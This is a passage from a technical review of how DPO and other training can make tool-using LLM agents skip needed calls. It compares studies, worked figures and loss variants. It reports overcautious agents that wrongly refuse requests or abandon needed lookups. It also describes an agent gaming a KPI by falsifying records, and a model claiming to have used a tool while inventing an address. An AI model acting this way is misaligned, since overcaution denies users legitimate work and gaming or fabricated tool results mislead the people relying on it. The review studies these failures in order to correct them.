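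The deployed run probably did not lose many needed calls. The share of retail attempts in which every expected action was correct rose from 41% to 46%, and the airline share stayed at 46%. Tang does not give these shares for the longer run or the failed run. The system records every tool call, so anyone who still has the logs could calculate the needed-call rate without training another model.

### A pilot with 72 pairs

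An even smaller dataset gave a worse result in *First-Unsafe-Step Counterfactual DPO for KPI-Gaming in Autonomous LLM Agents*, an undated, self-published paper by Uyar, an independent researcher. Uyar wanted to stop a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from cheating to reach a performance target, for example by falsifying records. The model did something seriously unsafe only 36 times in 384 training attempts. Uyar replaced each unsafe step with safe alternatives written from templates, which produced 72 pairs from nine scenarios.

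The test had eight other scenarios, each in two versions and run with three random seeds, which gave each model 48 attempts at 16 distinct cases. DPO made the agent both less useful and less safe. The original model reached its target in six attempts (12.5%) and the DPO-trained model in none, while the number of attempts with serious violations rose from three to six.

The six original successes came from two scenarios, three from each. If one version of each scenario succeeded with all three seeds, DPO lost two cases out of 16, which is too few to estimate how often such a loss would happen elsewhere.

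Uyar also fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses alone. It also failed to reach the target in any attempt, and it committed nine serious violations. DPO's push against rejected responses therefore can't fully explain the failures. The templates or the narrow range of scenarios may have caused them under both methods.

The pilot also gives little sign that the model stopped calling tools, although every rejected response was a step the model had executed. The refusal rate was zero before and after training. In the one pair of attempts that Uyar prints, both models called the command line three times. On the third call, the original model ran a script to validate incident reports, while the model trained with DPO only listed the script's file name. If that difference is typical, the trained model kept calling its tool but no longer made the call that carried out the task. Uyar does not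 report a needed-call rate or the reward margin.

### Agents that improved

Preference training on a small dataset does not always harm an agent. In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 30,395 successful demonstrations, then trained it with DPO for one pass over 1,150 pairs. Its average score on the retail and telecom parts of tau2-bench rose from 85.1% to 88.2%. The model completed about seven more of the 114 retail tasks, while its telecom score stayed at 96.5%.

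Yuan and colleagues built cleaner preference pairs than most. They saved the state of a simulated environment partway through a task, tried up to three different actions from that state, and let the model finish the task after each one. Both actions in a pair therefore followed the same conversation, and they kept the pair only if one action led to success and the other to failure. The chosen responses contained 1.12 tool calls on average and the rejected ones 1.20, so the dataset as a whole only slightly favoured fewer tool calls.

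The results were more mixed on a separate test of function calling. The score rose from 47.0% to 55.0% when the request lacked a necessary detail, but fell from 63.0% to 61.5% when a necessary function was missing. Each category had 200 tasks, so these changes amount to a gain of 16 tasks and a loss of three, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Chen and Yuille also improved the same 9-billion-parameter model that Tang used. Their training set paired each of 3,786 expert steps with a rejected action, which was a mistake the model was likely to make. Success on tau-bench retail rose from 21.7% after supervised fine-tuning to 41.4% with their method. Much of the method's stability came from keeping a supervised loss on the expert actions alongside the DPO loss. On a different tool-use test, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 90.9% with the full method and 72.5% without the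 supervised term, which was worse than the 83.4% it scored with supervised training alone.

In another variant, Chen and Yuille skipped the supervised training before DPO, and accuracy fell to zero because the model wrote actions that the software could not read. They attribute this to the model drifting away from the required format before the preference loss could help. That explanation is incomplete, because the untrained model had scored 45.2%. Training had apparently destroyed the model's existing ability to write valid calls. An agent can therefore lose the ability to call tools through broken formatting, even if it does not switch to answering in prose.

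Chen and Yuille repeatedly collected new mistakes from the current model and resumed preference training with those mistakes as the rejected responses. Their smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, improved for several rounds and then declined, so the fresh rejected responses didn't prevent over-optimisation. The 9-billion-parameter model reached its best score after one round and then stayed roughly level.

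These two projects used very different betas. Yuan and colleagues list a "base preference scale" of 1.0, which appears to be beta. Chen and Yuille divided 0.008 by the square root of the action's length, which gives 0.001 for a 64-token action. A beta that low would normally allow a very large log-ratio gap, but by their account the preference loss's initial push was about ten times weaker than the supervised term's. Beta alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent's training is safe.

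The dialogue agent in *DiaTool-DPO* (2025) is a further counterexample. Its scores for making tool calls and reporting their results stayed fairly stable across several versions of the loss, but supervised training on the preferred responses lowered them.

The test behind those scores supplies a correct conversation history at every turn, so one skipped call cannot cause later turns to fail. Stable scores on this test therefore do not guarantee that a model will keep making needed calls at the same rate in a live conversation.

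### The missing combination of measurements

Literature searches turned up no report that gives the number of pairs, the reward margin and the rate of tool calls for the same DPO run, though one may exist. Tang gives the number of pairs and the reward margin, and Uyar gives only the number of pairs.

*ToolRLA* (2026) reports a related behaviour, wrongful refusal, in an agent for financial questions that trained on 2,038 pairs labelled by compliance officers. After the first DPO run, the agent wrongly refused 8% of requests. The developers added about 300 pairs in which the preferred answer was helpful and the rejected one overcautious, and raised beta from 0.1 to 0.2. The rate fell to 1.5%. Because they made both changes together, the result does not show which one lowered the rate. A refusal rate also does not count cases where an agent answers confidently from memory without using its tools.

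Logging tool calls during training is not difficult. *CARE-PO* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, tracks the average number of calls per attempt, and its log shows one 27-billion-parameter model's calls dropping to zero as its success rate fell. Tracking the same average in a DPO run, only on tasks that need a tool, alongside the chosen reward and the margin, would show whether the calls disappear as the margin grows.

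## Experiments in which models stop making needed tool calls

Training without DPO can stop a model from making needed tool calls entirely. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, fine-tuned seven models on 160 plain-text examples, half of them refusals. Two of the models, which had fetched a web page in at least 95% of the tasks that required one, never did so after training. Two DPO experiments on agents produced models that were more cautious and less useful, but the experiments' scores do not separate skipped calls from other failures. Reinforcement learning, prompts and output settings can also stop a model from calling tools, so calls that disappear after DPO have several possible causes.

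### Counting calls and reading the opening marker

The needed-call rate depends on how researchers decide which tasks need a tool. Nawal and colleagues gave the model a web address and asked for a summary of the page, which it could read only by calling a retrieval tool. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested each model without tools and labelled a task as needing one if the model failed. Their labels differ between models, since a large model may manage a multiplication that a small one cannot. To measure the effect of training, a developer should label the tasks before training and use the same labels afterwards. If the tasks are relabelled after training, a model that has become worse at arithmetic will have more tasks labelled as needing a calculator, and the rates before and after training will cover different tasks.

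Researchers also differ on what counts as a call. Chen and colleagues count any response containing the marker that opens a call, whereas Nawal and colleagues count only well-formed calls to the tool provided. The difference matters most when training or steering has disturbed the model. When Chen and colleagues steered Gemma and gpt-oss strongly towards calling tools, some of the extra calls had invalid tool names.

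Sun and colleagues instructed two Llama models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. The models generated text stating that they would call one, but almost never produced a valid call. Accuracy dropped from 79.5% to 31.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 83.1% to 47.9% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

The second measure is the wrong-call rate, which is how often the model calls a tool when none is suitable. Suppose a model makes 95% of needed calls and a wrong call on 60% of tasks with no suitable tool. If training lowers the log-odds of a call by 2 nats on every task, the needed-call rate falls to 72% and the wrong-call rate to 17%. A developer who measured only wrong calls would see a large improvement and miss the drop in needed calls.

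The third measure, the log-probability of the opening marker, can show drift before the model stops calling, but it barely changes when calls are already very likely. If the marker's probability falls from 99.9% to 90%, its log-probability drops by only 0.1 nats, while the log-odds of a call drop by 4.7, so the log-odds are the better early warning on tasks that need a tool.

Chen and colleagues had to measure some models differently. For models that reason before acting, they had to skip the reasoning to reach the point where a tool call would begin. For gpt-oss, which has no single marker that opens a call, they compared the route to a tool call with the route to a direct answer.

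Chen and colleagues' steering experiment also bears on whether training could suppress tool calls in general. Using prompts that offered search, a calculator and Python, they averaged a model's internal activations where a call was likely and subtracted the average where one was unlikely. Subtracting twice the resulting vector from the activations lowered the tool-call marker's log-probability by 20 to 27 nats for six other tools, including translation and e-mail. A model can therefore have a general tendency to call tools. If DPO moved the activations in the same direction as this subtraction, it could suppress calls to tools that appear nowhere in the preference pairs. The experiment doesn't show that DPO does this, because Chen and colleagues did not train the models.

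### A DPO run that also rewarded correct calls

*The Reasoning Trap* applied DPO to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that the researchers had already trained with reinforcement learning on SynTool, a set of synthetic tasks that require several tool calls. That training had improved the model's task score but made it far more likely to invent tools or misuse irrelevant ones. To try to keep DPO from making the model passive, the researchers included pairs that rewarded correct calls alongside those that rewarded abstention.

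The researchers tested the model on 296 requests with no tool available and 296 with only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a weather question. A second language model judged whether each response was a hallucination.

| Model | Hallucinations, no tool | Hallucinations, distractor tool | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
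| With an added instruction to use only the tools provided | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| After DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO worked much better than the instruction, but the reward fell by about a quarter. Much of this pattern would appear if DPO had only undone part of the earlier reinforcement learning. The reward after DPO is about halfway between its values before and after reinforcement learning. Linear interpolation between those two models gives hallucination rates of about 64% and 78% at that reward. The actual rates are 7 or 8 percentage points lower, so DPO seems to have done somewhat better than a partial reversal. The comparison is rough, because the researchers report no error ranges and a partial reversal might not follow a straight line.

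As with Tang's failed run, the lower reward does not prove that the model made fewer needed calls. The needed-call rate fell by about a quarter if skipped calls caused the whole decline and the model did as well as before on the remaining tasks, but it may not have changed if other errors caused the decline. Since SynTool tasks require tools, counting the tasks without a call in the saved runs would show whether the rate fell.

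The hallucination rates include more than wrong tool calls. The judge also counted direct answers as hallucinations, because the model could not have known the information without the tool. In one example, the Qwen model before reinforcement learning claimed to have used an address-lookup tool and gave a restaurant's address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". A model could improve on this test by no longer inventing such answers, without changing how often it emits the opening marker.

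The paper doesn't report beta or the dataset size, even in its appendix on DPO, so the experiment can't show how the loss of tool calling depends on either. The paper also omits the proportions of the two kinds of pair. If most pairs involved missing tools, the pairs with correct calls may have been too few to offset them. Even an equal split might have protected only part of the skill. In the pairs with a suitable tool, the rejected response was a refusal rather than a faulty call, so the easiest distinction to learn was whether to call a tool, but SynTool also requires choosing the right call.

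### Safety against helpfulness in ToolEmu

The second DPO experiment, from *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026), measured caution more broadly. Plaut trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but contain a risk, such as an instruction to raise a patient's dose without stating the new amount. Other language models gave each attempt separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

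Plaut collected attempts from 27 models and paired attempts whose scores differed by at least 2. The safety-only and helpfulness-only datasets contained 10,151 to 13,380 pairs but drew on only 144 tasks, an average of 70 to 93 pairs per task, so a dataset with thousands of pairs can cover few distinct situations. Each training run used half the tasks and kept the other half for testing.

Safety training made all four models safer and less helpful. Across all training configurations, a linear fit between the changes in the two scores explained 77% of the variation. Training on the average of both scores gave a result on the same line, although those datasets were much smaller. A beta of 0.05 led to slightly larger changes than a beta of 0.1, but the pattern was the same.

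Safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated among the attempts used for training, and some models scored well on both, so this trade-off was not inherent in the data. According to Plaut, an agent that uses tools to find a safe approach and then acts usually scores 3 on both. An agent that presents clear options without acting scores 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, and one that refuses completely usually scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. Only risky calls that the agent carries out lower the safety score, so an agent that makes no calls is almost always rated safe, and a high safety score does not show that an agent uses its tools well.

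One printed example shows how safety training can stop a model from completing a needed lookup. A user asked for a larger dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, for a named patient. The original Qwen model guessed a dose and entered it in the record. After safety training, the model wrote a valid request for the patient's details, but in the same turn it gave a final answer asking the user for the dose. The final answer ended the attempt, so the lookup never ran. The evaluator gave this attempt 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. A count of call markers would still include this lookup, so it would overstate the number of calls executed.

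Asking for the dose was much safer than guessing it, and a single example doesn't show how often models stopped making lookups. The trade-off could come mostly from fewer reckless actions, which would be correct abstention, or from fewer lookups. Plaut's scores don't show which, but counting executed lookups in the transcripts separately from calls that change a record could.

Later helpfulness training did little to reverse the caution. When Plaut trained models first for safety and then for helpfulness, about 84% of the safety gap between the two kinds of training remained. In the opposite order, only 11% of the helpfulness gap remained at a beta of 0.05 and 4% at 0.1. If lost lookups are part of the change, a second round of DPO on helpful examples may not restore them. Plaut notes that the helpfulness training could also have been ineffective.

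### Refusal training without rejected responses

Nawal and colleagues measured tool calls directly. They paired each of 296 web pages with a benign request to summarise the page and a harmful request that the page could help with. A summary requires the page's text, so the share of benign requests that led to a call shows how often a model makes needed calls in this one type of task.

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, not DPO. The data consisted of 80 harmful requests, each with a short refusal, and 80 benign instructions with ordinary answers from GPT-4o. No example contained a tool description or a tool call. The researchers trained small adapters on compressed copies of the models for three passes through the data, or about 60 updates of eight examples each. The learning rate was 0.0002, which is 40 times the rate in Tang's deployed run. They trained each model once.

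| Model | Calls on benign requests, before and after | Calls on harmful requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% to 99.0% | 70.3% to 50.7% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 99.7% to 94.9% | 84.5% to 29.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 100% to 95.9% | 89.9% to 28.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% to 80.7% | 64.2% to 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% to 100% | 69.6% to 99.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 100% to 0% | 44.3% to 0% |
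| Mistral-7B | 95.3% to 0% | 7.8% to 0% |

Nawal and colleagues studied whether learning to refuse in text also reduces harmful calls. They excluded Granite, Mistral-7B and Qwen from that analysis as failures of the training recipe. Qwen had started to repeat tool-call tokens. Granite and Mistral-7B are the most informative cases for over-abstention, because both went from almost always making a needed call to never making one. That change is far too large to be sampling noise.

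Supervised training has no rejected responses, reward margin or beta, so DPO's push against rejected responses cannot explain this result. All 160 examples began with prose, so each update made a prose opening more likely. The chosen responses in a preference dataset can have the same effect if they are all prose. Before blaming the DPO loss for calls that disappeared after DPO, a developer therefore also needs to train the same starting model on the chosen responses alone, as Uyar did.

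The pilot does not show whether the refusals or the ordinary answers made the models stop calling tools. A run on the 80 benign examples alone would help to separate the two causes. If the calls still disappeared, the models had probably learned to answer in prose, not to refuse. *The Reasoning Trap* found the opposite effect when reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, without tools, made a Qwen model more likely to hallucinate tool use. Training on data without tools can therefore make a model too reluctant or too eager to call them.

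The same examples and settings left the benign call rate anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on the model. A separate steering test offers a partial explanation. Before the fine-tuning, Nawal and colleagues found an internal direction associated with refusing in text and moved each model's activations along it. Compared with moving them along a random direction, this lowered the call rate by 5.8 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 33.3 in Hermes and 71.4 in Mistral-Nemo, and raised it by 11.9 in Qwen. Refusal training later reduced harmful calls in the same three models, with the reductions in the same order of size, and increased them in Qwen.

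This agreement suggests that training a model on one behaviour can affect another that it represents similarly. The evidence is tentative because the researchers chose the steering strength separately for each model, and Qwen's repeated tokens make its increase hard to interpret. For the other three models, either the calls were too rare or the random direction was too disruptive for a useful comparison.

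Refusing in text and not calling a tool are separate behaviours. Before any fine-tuning, 33.6% of the tool calls on harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn. We therefore cannot tell from a change in the refusal rate alone whether tool calls have recovered or disappeared.

Retaining 95% to 99% of benign calls may also overstate how well a model has kept its ability to call tools, since summarising a page is an easy case. Nawal and colleagues wrote a harder set of benign requests that ask for educational or protective information on the same harmful topics. Even before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B called the tool on only 33.4% of these, compared with 95.3% of the summary requests, while the other six models called it almost every time. A model that has learned to refuse would probably stop calling the tool on the harder requests first, so they would be a more sensitive test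 after training.

### Reinforcement learning that rewards fewer calls

Many agents go through reinforcement learning as well as DPO, and a reward for efficiency can eliminate tool calls even without DPO. Developers have reason to use such a reward because agents often make unnecessary calls. *CARE-PO* examined 221 attempts at long research tasks and classed 68% of the calls as removable without breaking the chain of evidence. In one of its tests, a trained model matched the original's success rate with 58.6% fewer calls.

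Training can teach a model to skip needed tool calls because it compares the model's attempts with one another. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, and training favours those that score above the group's average. OTC-PO, a method from 2025, measures efficiency against the fewest calls in any correct attempt in the group. Suppose four correct attempts use five, four, three and no calls, and that the one with no calls guessed the answer. OTC-PO then measures efficiency against zero calls, and training favours attempts like the guess. As the model makes fewer calls, the minimum used for comparison also falls.

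Once every attempt in a group makes no tool calls, they all get the same efficiency reward. If their answers are also all wrong, their total scores are identical and the model learns nothing from the group. It may not recover, because it has no successful call to learn from. In *CARE-PO*, the 27-billion-parameter model whose calls dropped to zero had been trained with a conventional efficiency reward.

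*CARE-PO* proposes a training method that tries to prevent this in several ways. It sets a budget of calls for each task before training, so the standard does not change during training. An attempt that makes no calls counts as having used the full budget, even if its answer is correct. Each group also includes a successful attempt from the training data, so the model's attempts can be compared with a success even when they all fail. The number of calls stayed well above zero at all three model sizes, including 27 billion parameters, with the same learning rate and number of steps as the run that collapsed.

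DPO has no explicit penalty for tool calls, but its preference data can introduce one. If developers prefer the shorter of two successful attempts, the chosen responses will contain fewer calls than the rejected ones. Because the pairs are fixed, the standard for brevity cannot keep shifting during training as it can in reinforcement learning. However, the loss continues to reward a wider gap between the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses after the model has learned to be brief.

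### Rewards for accuracy alone

A model can stop calling tools even when its reward does not directly depend on tool use. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and can use an image zoom and a Python interpreter. Each version first learned from 2,000 examples, and the three sets differed in how many calls their tool-using examples contained. All three versions were then trained for 32 updates with the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers.

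| Calls per tool-using example | Questions with a call, before and after | Final accuracy with tools | Final accuracy without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% to 75.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| 2 or 3 | 58.5% to 20.8% | 67.7% | 70.6% |
| 4 or more | 50.6% to 5.4% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

One of the three models had nearly stopped using its tools, but this could not be detected from accuracy with tools, which was almost the same in all three. The model with the steepest fall had also learned from examples with the least reasoning before each call, an average of 161 tokens compared with 623 in the one-call examples. Hu and colleagues suggest that it had learned to make calls without learning when they help.

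They explain the falling call rate with a simplified model of training on a single question. Write I for the probability that an attempt uses a tool, C for the accuracy of attempts that use one, and D for the accuracy of those that do not. Then

rate of change of I = I · (1 − I) · (C − D)

Calls become more common if attempts with a tool succeed more often than attempts without one, and rarer if they succeed less often. Under the same assumptions, long training multiplies the initial odds of a call by the initial ratio C/D. For example, if the model starts by calling a tool in 50% of attempts, and attempts succeed 30% of the time with a tool and 60% without, the odds halve and the call rate settles at 33%.

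The fall in the call rate from 50.6% to 5.4% is larger than this formula predicts. Before reinforcement learning, that model's accuracy was 43.5% with tools available and 63.5% without. If its tool-free attempts were as accurate as its answers with tools removed, attempts with a call were right about 24% of the time. The formula then gives a final call rate of about 28%. This estimate is crude because it uses averages, which hide differences between questions. The formula also treats each question separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all of them, so learning that a call fails on one question can make calls less likely on others.

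For most of these questions, fewer calls were probably an improvement. The model whose call rate fell most was still 2.7 percentage points more accurate without tools after training, so its low call rate is not evidence of over-abstention. The average could still hide a small group of questions that the model can answer only with a tool. To check, a developer would have to test each question with and without tools, then calculate the call rate on those that need one.

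The same selection can occur in a DPO dataset that pairs successful attempts with failed ones. In the example, attempts with a call succeed 30% of the time and attempts without one succeed 60% of the time. If there are equally many of each, 33% of the successful attempts contain a call, compared with 64% of the failed ones. Training on random pairs of these attempts would teach the model that calls tend to be wrong. That would be reasonable for that model on those tasks, but harmful if the model also avoided calls on tasks that cannot be done without a tool.

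### Prompts and output settings

A prompt can also reduce tool calls without any training. Sun and colleagues changed only the system prompt, telling the model that tools were expensive and that it should use them sparingly. Their benchmark includes easy tasks, which most models can do without tools, and hard ones, which they almost never can. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model made fewer calls on both. Accuracy fell by 17.3 percentage points on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones for each call per task that the model cut. A developer who deploys a DPO-trained model and a stricter prompt together could wrongly attribute the prompt's effect to DPO.

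Output constraints can block tool calls completely. The software that runs a model can enforce a response format by removing, at each step, every token that would violate the format. Suppose a developer requires each response to be a record that begins with an opening brace. If the marker that opens a tool call is not a permitted first token, the model cannot start with a call, even if it gives the marker a probability of 95%. The needed-call rate for calls at the start of a response drops to zero, although the model's weights have not changed.

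This kind of constraint affects every checkpoint equally, including the reference model, and does not depend on beta or the reward margin. A developer can detect it by reading the marker's log-probability before the software removes the forbidden tokens. Reading it afterwards would make the model appear to have lost the behaviour. A format that applies only to the final answer, and leaves the opening marker available beforehand, would not block calls.

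### Telling the causes apart

Comparisons that change one thing at a time can separate these causes, using a fixed set of tasks that need a tool.

| Possible cause | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| DPO's push against rejected responses | Calls survive supervised training on the chosen responses but not DPO on the same pairs |
| Training text without tool calls | Calls disappear under both methods, and return when the data include correct calls |
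| A reward for fewer calls | Calls disappear during reinforcement learning, even on tasks where accuracy falls as a result |
| A reward for accuracy alone | Calls disappear mainly on tasks where attempts without tools had succeeded more often |
| A new system prompt | The trained model makes the calls again under the old prompt |
| An output constraint | The model from before DPO makes no calls either under the same output settings |

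The prompt and output settings are the quickest to check because doing so requires no training. If the model was trained in several stages, testing the version saved after each one shows when it stopped making the calls. There may be more than one cause.

Testing a model's internal activations can show what kind of damage it has suffered. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from these activations, before the model generates anything, whether a task needs a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly between 89% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. It worked even for the Llama models that had written about calls without making them. A model can therefore fail to call a tool even when its activations contain the information that it needs one.

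Nobody appears to have applied this test before and after a DPO run that removed needed calls. If a new classifier trained on the activations after DPO did as well as the one trained before, DPO would have preserved the information about whether a tool is needed and changed how the model uses it. The kind of steering Chen and colleagues used might then restore some of the calls without retraining. If the new classifier did much worse, the model would have lost some of that information, and making it call tools more readily would bring back wrong calls along with needed ones.

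## Tests of changes to the training loss

Some changes to the DPO loss limit how far the chosen and rejected responses can separate, and others stop the chosen response from losing probability, but none of the losses described here does both. For agents, the best-supported change is a supervised term that trains the model to reproduce the chosen response. It helped the tool-using models that Chen and Yuille trained, and the company Giga used it on an assistant that serves real customers. The results for most other losses come from chat, factual questions or reasoning. None of the tests reports a needed-call rate, so a developer who adopts one of these losses still has to measure it.

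### Settings that need no new loss

Before changing the loss, a developer can raise beta, lower the learning rate, train for fewer steps, or save several checkpoints and keep the one that does best on real tasks.

Raising beta is the least reliable of these on its own. On a small dataset whose labels don't conflict, it mostly slows the gap's growth, and extra passes through the data can offset the slowdown. Tuning for chat quality can also lead to a lower beta. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, tried three betas on each of three models and picked the settings with the best win rate on a chat test. The selected settings always used the lowest beta (0.03 for two models and 0.01 for the third). With those settings, DPO lowered the average score on seven general benchmarks by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

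A lower learning rate or a shorter run limits how far the weights move, which reduces both the useful and the harmful effects of training. Settings that are safe for one project may be wrong for another. Giga's *Teaching a language model to stop thinking out loud* (2026) describes a run with four times the learning rate of Tang's deployed run, half its beta and about as many steps. The company found no collapse in its checks, but it had 3,526 pairs and passed through them once, while Tang had 161. Giga's model ranked over 95% of held-out pairs correctly by step 25 of 105, and the company advises against a second pass.

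Early stopping works only if the developer judges checkpoints by the right measure. Barla and colleagues found that choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss gave a worse model. A developer can instead save the adapter every 20 steps and run the agent on real tasks afterwards, so Barla and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that early stopping is not an option because nobody can monitor output quality during training. This is slow, since testing five checkpoints on 220 tasks each takes 1,100 agent runs. Picking the best of several checkpoints also inflates its score, so the final figure should come from tasks not used to choose the checkpoint.

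Tang, Plaut and *ToolRLA* all varied one or more of these settings on agents, but none isolated the effect on needed tool calls.

Early stopping can only select a checkpoint from the training run. If an agent no longer makes necessary tool calls by the time it learns the preference, no checkpoint is good, and the developer has to change the loss or the data.

### What each loss restrains

Here a is the chosen response's log-ratio, b is the rejected response's, and g is the gap a − b. The developer sets α, λ and M.

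| Method | Loss on one pair | Stops widening the gap? | Holds up the chosen response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βg) | No | No |
| IPO | (g − 1/(2β))² | Yes, at 1/(2β) | No |
| DPO-Positive | −log σ(β[g − λ · max(0, −a)]) | No | Yes |
| DPO with a supervised term | −log σ(βg) − α · log π(chosen) | No | Yes |
| N-DPO | length-normalised DPO loss + λ · (log of the pair's total probability relative to the reference)² | No | Only the pair's total |
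| PEPO | −log σ(βg + λ), for several models on separate data | Not with a fixed λ | No |
| GAW-PO | −log σ(β[a − b with a weight on each token]) | No | Indirectly |
| BDM-DPO | −log σ(min(βg, M)) | Yes, at M/β | No |

### A finite target for the gap

IPO's loss is the squared distance between the log-ratio gap and a fixed target of 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at a beta of 0.1 and 1 nat at 0.5. Training widens the gap when it is below the target and narrows it when it is above, whereas DPO never narrows the gap. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, writes the loss as (βg − 1/2)². This is the same loss multiplied by β², so it has the same minimum but needs a different weight when combined with another term.

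The target follows from a different objective. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out, IPO maximises the probability that the model's response would beat one from a fixed source, minus the KL penalty. The ideal model reweights each response's reference probability by

exp( average probability of winning / β )

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that IPO resists over-optimisation because it optimises a probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can overwhelm the KL penalty.

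Suppose the source gives two responses equally often and judges always prefer the first. If a response's comparison with itself counts as half a win, the first response wins 75% of its comparisons and the second wins 25%. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by a beta of 0.1 gives the 5-nat target. If only 80% of judges preferred the first response, the ideal gap would be 3 nats under IPO and 13.9 under DPO. With a single label per pair, IPO's target is 5 nats, as if the preference were unanimous, while DPO's gap has no limit.

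A finite target can be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than the target gap, a model with zero IPO loss still ranks the rejected response first. In the earlier example, the correct call has a probability of 0.1% and the prose answer has 20%, so the reference model favours the prose by 5.3 nats. Even with zero IPO loss at a beta of 0.1, the call is only 0.74 times as likely as the prose. Lowering beta to 0.05 doubles the target to 10 nats and fixes this pair, but it also doubles the target for pairs that didn't need the change.

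IPO controls the difference between two log-ratios, but both can still fall together, as they did in the one-word experiments by Razin and colleagues. Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO over-optimised less than DPO on summaries, but it may perform somewhat worse in ordinary training. Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass over 209,000 pairs, with a beta of 0.1 for both losses. The average score on eleven benchmarks rose from 39.86 to 41.02 with DPO and to 40.66 with IPO. The difference between the log-ratios has little chance to grow too large in a single pass over so much data, so this test mostly measures how much performance IPO loses, not how much it reduces over-optimisation. None of these three groups gave their models tools.

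### DPO-Positive

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in *Smaug* (2024). It subtracts a penalty from the gap whenever the chosen response is less probable than it was under the reference model. In the earlier worked example, one model raised the chosen response's log-probability by 2 nats and lowered the rejected one's by 8, while another lowered the chosen response's by 5 and the rejected one's by 15. DPO's loss is the same for both models because each has a gap of 10. With λ set to 1, DPO-Positive leaves the first model's gap at 10 but reduces the second's to 5.

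When the chosen response's probability is below its reference value, the penalty multiplies the upward push on that response by 1 + λ. For the chosen response to keep falling, the overlap between the two responses' gradients has to be 1 + λ times as large as it would need to be under DPO. The rejected response's log-probability can still fall without limit, so the gap between the two responses can still grow without limit.

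DPO-Positive's penalty depends on the chosen response's total log-probability, which is a weakness for tool calling. If the log-probability of a call's opening marker falls by 5 nats while that of the arguments rises by 5, the total doesn't change and DPO-Positive adds no penalty, even though the model has become much less likely to make the call.

### A supervised term on the chosen response

The supervised term adds the chosen response's negative log-probability to the loss, which pushes up the probability of every token in that response, including a tool-call marker. This push stays constant as the margin grows, while DPO's weakens. At a beta of 0.1, DPO pushes on each log-probability with a strength of 0.05 at the start and 0.0007 at a margin of 5. A supervised term with a weight of 1 pushes with a strength of 1 if it sums over the tokens, or 0.05 if it averages over a 20-token call.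 Two developers could therefore both report a weight of 1 but train with supervised terms of very different strengths.

Theory supports the supervised term. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a cautious objective, in which the model trains against the least favourable reward consistent with the recorded comparisons. The paper shows that this objective reduces to a preference loss plus a supervised loss, and proves a single-policy guarantee for it. Barla and colleagues explain that the guarantee requires a known baseline model close to the source of the data. Liu and colleagues suggest using the distribution of chosen responses as the baseline, so the supervised term uses those responses.

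Giga calls this combination RPO, for "regularized preference optimization", but *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the same initials for a method that compares responses across different prompts. A developer who sees "RPO" in a paper or configuration file has to check the formula to tell which method it refers to.

The supervised term gave very uneven results in the text experiments by Im and colleagues, who trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for one pass over UltraFeedback. The chat columns give the percentage of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4's, corrected for length. The other columns give the change in average score on seven benchmarks of knowledge and common sense.

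| Training | Mistral: chat | Mistral: benchmarks | Llama: chat | Llama: benchmarks | OLMo: chat | OLMo: benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | – | 18.8 | – | 4.5 | – |
| DPO | 23.7 | −2.8 | 21.7 | −3.3 | 9.0 | −1.6 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2 | +0.8 | 15.9 | +1.4 | 4.4 | +1.3 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 20.1 | +3.9 | 4.1 | +0.5 | 2.7 | −4.9 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 | −1.0 | 25.0 | +3.0 | 9.9 | +0.7 |

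DPO-Positive avoided the benchmark losses but left chat quality no better than before training. Its constraint seems to have blocked much of what models normally learn from DPO. Adding the supervised term gave Mistral the best benchmark scores of any method but made OLMo worse on both the benchmarks and chat quality.

The collapse of Llama's chat score to 4.1 may not fairly reflect the method. On an easier version of the chat test, the paper reports 76.43% for it in the main table but 93.52% in an appendix table. Llama also ranked only 38% of held-out pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. The paper lists the settings searched for DPO and N-DPO but not the weight of the supervised term, so a badly chosen weight could have caused the collapse.

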